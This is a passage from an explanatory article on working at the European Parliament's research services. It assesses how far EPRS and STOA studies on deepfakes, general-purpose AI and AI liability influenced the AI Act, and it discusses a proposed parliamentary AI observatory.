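The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) runs the competitions. Candidates who pass go on a reserve list from which the institutions recruit, so passing does not guarantee a job, let alone one on AI. A temporary or contract post is often a more direct route for a specialist, because the notice describes a particular job. Secondment would suit someone at a national AI authority or a government AI safety institute. A trainee has little influence over what EPRS publishes but can learn how the notes are produced and who writes them. EPSO and the Parliament post current openings on their websites, and each notice gives the grade, which determines the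 pay.

The main drawback of the job is that analysts give up the freedom to campaign. EPRS promises MEPs "independent, objective and authoritative information", and its analysts have to serve members who want stricter AI rules as well as members who want to repeal them. An analyst who had signed an open letter for a pause in AI development could hardly then brief a sceptical MEP on the AI Act. The EU's Staff Regulations also require officials to be impartial and loyal to the Union, to get permission for outside work, and to tell their institution before they publish anything about the Union's activities.

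Analysts can exercise judgement while remaining neutral. Kemp criticised the Commission's spending priorities in an official note, and Madiega decided which researchers MEPs would read about. Analysts also keep working with the same MEPs and assistants after a campaign ends, and may be asked for advice while a clause can still be changed. Giving up open advocacy is worthwhile for someone who wants to improve MEPs' understanding of AI risk over many years, but someone with one urgent amendment in mind would do better outside, where they can argue for it openly.

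### The Parliament's AI platform

MEPs and their assistants also put their questions to chatbots. By July 2026, about 2,100 people in the Parliament, roughly a fifth of the staff, used AI every day. The Parliament was then testing its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral, as Stanciuc reported. It hoped to begin the rollout as early as September. The platform is meant to stop people pasting draft laws into public tools, but it will also give a parliamentary assistant an instant answer to a question that might otherwise have gone to an analyst. The assistant will then have to catch any invented law or misread study in the answer.

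## How AI studies were used in the AI Act debates

*STOA's key work on artificial intelligence*, a page from STOA's own outlet, the European Science-Media Hub, says STOA "has been feeding the discussions" in the Parliament towards the AI Act. It also calls STOA's work "fundamental" in preparing the Parliament's discussions of five other laws, including the Digital Services Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The page does not name any study, MEP or clause. The European Parliament's *AI-related activities* says STOA was working on AI before the 2019 to 2024 term.

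The claim may well be true, but it is too vague to check. Anyone deciding whether to spend a year on a STOA study needs evidence they can check, and the public documents contain four grades of it, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Parliament ordered the study for a specific file | Someone wanted the analysis, or a procedure required it | Whether anyone read it |
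| A parliamentary text cites the study | The people drafting the text knew it existed | Whether it changed their minds |
| A provision matches a recommendation | The idea got into the law | Where the idea came from |
| A negotiator testifies that the study led to the change | A causal link, according to someone who was there | Whether the negotiator remembers correctly or is being polite |

A match between a study's recommendation and a provision in the AI Act is stronger evidence of influence if the provision was missing from earlier drafts and few other people were asking for it. MEPs rarely say that a study influenced them, since they have little reason to credit it for their own amendments. EPRS also answers individual MEPs in confidence, so some of its influence leaves no public trace.

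### The studies of 2020 and 2021

In June 2020 STOA published *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor. The GDPR is the EU's main data protection law. Sartor concluded that it did not need major changes for AI, but that companies and citizens needed much more guidance on how to apply it. The study came out ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it cannot have been commissioned for that file. There is also little point in looking for a provision of the Act that matches Sartor's advice, because he advised against major changes to the GDPR and the Act left it in place. The question has since come back. In October 2026 the Council agreed its position on proposals that would ease the use of personal data for training AI. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares,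 2026) describes this as a point of dispute among MEPs.

Two EPRS studies from September 2020, both by Tatjana Evas, are much better documented. The Parliament cannot propose laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and EPRS then assesses what EU action would add to separate national rules. Evas did this for one request on AI ethics and another on civil liability, the rules on who must pay for damage. She estimated that a common ethical framework could add €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. For liability, she estimated €54.8 billion, or €498.3 billion if wider effects such as fewer accidents were included.

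The Parliament adopted both resolutions on 20 October 2020, and each cites its assessment. The ethics resolution also lists five STOA briefings and studies, including *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* These studies therefore have the first two grades of evidence. But the rapporteurs had published their draft reports in April, five months before the assessments came out. Evas may have shared results earlier, but the published figures mainly supported a request that the rapporteurs had already written. It is also doubtful that the resolutions produced the AI Act, because Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019, before she became President of the Commission.

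European Parliament (2021), a draft report by the special committee on AI, opens with a long list of documents, including a Council of Europe publication and a working paper from the European University Institute. A paper can get onto such a list without a contract from STOA, which helps outside researchers. But when the list is this long, a place on it is poor evidence that the paper persuaded anyone.

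In July 2021, EPRS published Hubert Dalli's appraisal of the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act. EPRS produces such appraisals routinely, so this one is little evidence of demand from MEPs. Because an appraisal judges the quality of the Commission's analysis and proposes no amendments, it is almost impossible to match this one to amendments that MEPs tabled. Its most likely use was as a source of awkward questions for the Commission.

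### Deepfakes, option by option

The STOA study *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen et al., July 2021) is the best test of how AI studies were used, because it contained concrete options and came out early enough to influence the AI Act debates. It grouped those options by whether they addressed the technology, the creation of a deepfake, its circulation, its target or its audience. The European Parliamentary Research Service's options brief of the same title (2021) focused on the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR.

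The European Science-Media Hub's *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021) said that the study's findings "directly support" the AI Act. This is fair if it doesn't imply that the Act's duty to disclose deepfakes came from the study. The duty was already in the Commission's text of April 2021, three months before the study, so the study could still affect only the details.

| Option in the study | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
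|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify how to label deepfakes | Users must disclose them; no method given | A clearly visible label, with the creator's name where possible | Clear disclosure, at the latest on first exposure |
| Limit the exceptions to labelling | Exempts crime-fighting and whatever free expression, art or science requires | Keeps a broad exemption, with a lighter duty for evidently creative works | Exempts crime-fighting; lighter duty for evidently creative works |
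| Put duties on providers of the technology | None specific to deepfakes | Generative models need safeguards against illegal content | Providers must mark AI output in machine-readable form |
| Treat deepfake technology as high-risk | No | No | No |
| Ban certain applications | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |

Three of the five options have some counterpart in the final Act. The closest match is the narrower set of exceptions, a fairly technical point that few campaigners would have thought of. However, the Parliament's position kept the broad exemption for free expression, while the Council, which STOA does not serve, had already replaced it in December 2022 with a narrower one for evidently creative works. A national official may have read the study, but the drafts are evidence against influence through MEPs.

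The Parliament did more on labelling, where its June 2023 text was much more specific than the Commission's. That fits the study's advice, but a year of realistic AI images could also explain it. The machine-readable mark is also hard to attribute to the study, because researchers and AI companies were widely discussing watermarks by 2023.

Legislators took longer to act on the option of a ban. In 2021 Mariëtte van Huijstee told the European Science-Media Hub that a ban might be justified for non-consensual pornography and political disinformation campaigns. In March 2026 the MEPs negotiating the amendments to the AI Act proposed outlawing models that produce sexual deepfakes, as the Council had already done, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. The Parliament approved the amendments in June, including what a Parliament press release called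 a "nudifier" app ban. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The part of van Huijstee's suggestion covering non-consensual pornography thus became law after nearly five years. The more immediate cause was probably the scandal the previous winter over sexualised images of real people made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

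### General-purpose AI, the hard case

For researchers who study advanced AI, the most important rules are those on general-purpose models, and it is very hard to say who was behind them. The Commission's proposal contained nothing similar to the duties that the Parliament's position of June 2023 placed on developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, and document their models, regardless of how the models were later used.

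ChatGPT explains the urgency and probably the strictness of the Parliament's June 2023 position on general-purpose AI, but legislators were already working on the subject. The Council had put general-purpose AI into a draft of the Act as early as November 2021. It settled its own position, which would have extended many of the high-risk rules to these models, six days after ChatGPT came out. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, and the Parliament's position was the first draft of the Act to take full account of such systems.

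Campaign groups had helped to put it there. The Future of Life Institute had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. In a later paper, cited by Gstrein and colleagues, it recommended treating foundation models and generative AI as parts of that category. The final Act uses a single category, but the paper was written for the negotiations with the Council, so it cannot explain the text that the Parliament had already adopted in June.

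Academics have the clearest textual evidence of influence on the debates. Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on "broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The Parliament's definition in June 2023 used the same term and almost the same words. The wording alone shows where the definition came from, though this is much weaker influence than shaping a policy would be.

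Industry's influence is easier to see in what the text left out. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Neither the Parliament's position nor the final Act treated them that way. Other companies lobbied for the same thing, and many people with no stake also thought the high-risk rules were a bad fit for these systems.

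Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss and advised him on digital policy, described the Parliament's aim in 2023 as a "holistic value chain" perspective. Gstrein and colleagues explain that a harm such as language bias can start early in a model's development, so the Parliament wanted developers to deal with it there rather than leave it to the companies that build products on the model. Zenner was close to the talks, but he does not single out STOA or EPRS for credit.

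EPRS's main contribution before the committee vote was Madiega's note of 31 March 2023. The news site Euractiv reported that the lead MEPs had circulated their own proposal for obligations on general-purpose AI by 14 March, so the note did not start the discussion. Its content also does not closely match the text the Parliament adopted in June. Of the outside proposals in the note, the Parliament adopted neither Hacker, Engel and Mauer's focus on high-risk applications nor Engler and Renda's voluntary commitments. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop's proposal came closest to the June text.

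The final Act's systemic risk category resembles Helberger and Diakopoulos's proposal, but it was not in the Parliament's June position. It emerged from negotiations with the Council that autumn, when France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the member states resisting the Parliament's approach. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects in those talks, which ended in December after a 36-hour session. A few people reached the compromise in private, so a note written for all MEPs in March is unlikely to have been its source.

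Hundreds of MEPs voted on the position in June without having negotiated any of it. The EPRS note gave them a short explanation of the technology and the main proposals, and it may have made some of them more comfortable voting for rules on a technology they had only just heard of. The note was useful, but it would be a mistake to tell a funder that it produced the general-purpose AI chapter.

### The liability directive

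An in-house study can also be ambitious, specific and well timed for the Parliament, and still produce no result. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have given them easier access to evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. This was weaker than what the Parliament had requested in 2020, when it wanted operators of high-risk AI to pay even if nobody could show that they were at fault.

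The Legal Affairs committee asked EPRS for a complementary impact assessment, which fills gaps in the Commission's own. Philipp Hacker, a law professor and one of the researchers whose proposals Madiega had summarised the year before, wrote it. In the study, published in September 2024, he criticised the Commission for neglecting some options, including stricter liability. He recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other high-impact systems, and turning it into a regulation on software liability in general, which would apply directly in every member state.

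The study was ordered for a specific file, and its recommendations were precise enough to use in amending a law. Less than five months later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela, speaking to the Parliament on 22 October 2026, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council". Síkela added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues. A better study would hardly have changed this, since the main obstacle was a group of national governments that had not asked for the study.

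MEPs are still debating liability for harm caused by AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the MEPs pointing to gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents. Benifei, who had led on the AI Act, argues that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim. In the October debate, van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer would have to pay. Voss, a conservative, proposed international inspections with mandatory testing and liability requirements.

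Soares's account of the debate does not mention Hacker's study. The study may still prove useful if the Commission proposes new liability rules, because the committee will already have a detailed set of options and will not need to wait a year for one. In October, however, the Commission was still defending the withdrawal.

### What MEPs do with expert studies

These cases are consistent with earlier research on how politicians use evidence. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss described how politicians whose minds are made up use research as ammunition. Christina Boswell found that expert knowledge on immigration gave the Commission authority and supported policies it already preferred. The October 2020 resolutions fit this pattern rather well, since the requests were drafted before the figures in billions of euros appeared.

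MEPs may not read the studies themselves, either. Busby and Belkacem (2013) found in *Coping with the Information Overload* that MEPs' assistants filter what reaches their employers, so the assistant is often the person a researcher should write for. A study can be cited in a resolution because one assistant or committee official remembered it.

Studies can influence politicians without changing their minds about a vote. The objection that studies mostly justify existing positions is serious, but it leaves out this kind of influence. Weiss also described a slower process, which she called enlightenment, in which ideas from research spread until politicians take them for granted and cannot say where they first met them. Technology assessment practitioners make a similar case. Decker and Ladikas (2004), in *Bridges between Science, Society and Policy*, counted raising knowledge and forming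 opinions as effects of an assessment, alongside prompting action. A list of options can affect which amendments an MEP thinks of, even if that MEP already knows how to vote.

This reply is plausible but a little too convenient, because if an idea can influence people who have forgotten its source, no study ever has to count as a failure. A fairer claim in the deepfakes case is that the study probably helped to keep exceptions and provider duties under discussion, and the successive drafts show that these points were open. Establishing more than that would require asking the negotiators what they had read before they drafted each clause, preferably without mentioning STOA first.

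### The proposed AI observatory

The Parliament seems to think it needs more analysis of AI. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that it adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI on 12 November 2026, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. The resolution proposes a "European Parliament AI observatory", a budget-neutral administrative unit to support the committees. According to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026), its tasks would include evaluating AI laws already in force and analysing AI's effects on democracy and on the balance between the EU institutions. The resolution also calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, so interest in large-scale risk extends beyond a few MEPs.

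In the European Parliament's draft of March 2026, *σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Greek version), the rapporteur, the Greek conservative Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, describes a permanent observatory that would give all committees independent expertise. It would also monitor the AI systems that the Parliament itself uses and help to watch for AI's effects on elections, but it would have no power to regulate or enforce anything. Kefalogiannis wanted the observatory to attend, by invitation, meetings of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. An analyst at those meetings would hear about problems with the law long before they appeared in a Commission report.

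The Constitutional Affairs committee's draft does not mention STOA or EPRS, and its opening list of documents includes none of their studies. One reason may be that the committee was not among the eleven that nominated STOA's members in January 2026. The omission is still striking because the draft is about Parliament's need for analysis of AI, and Parliament's ethics resolution had cited five STOA publications six years earlier.

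The resolution does not create the observatory, because it is not binding and the Parliament's Bureau decides how the administration is organised. The observatory would be "budget-neutral", meaning it would get no new money. Under the draft, it should build on existing expertise and services, so its analysts would probably come from EPRS, where some already write about AI.
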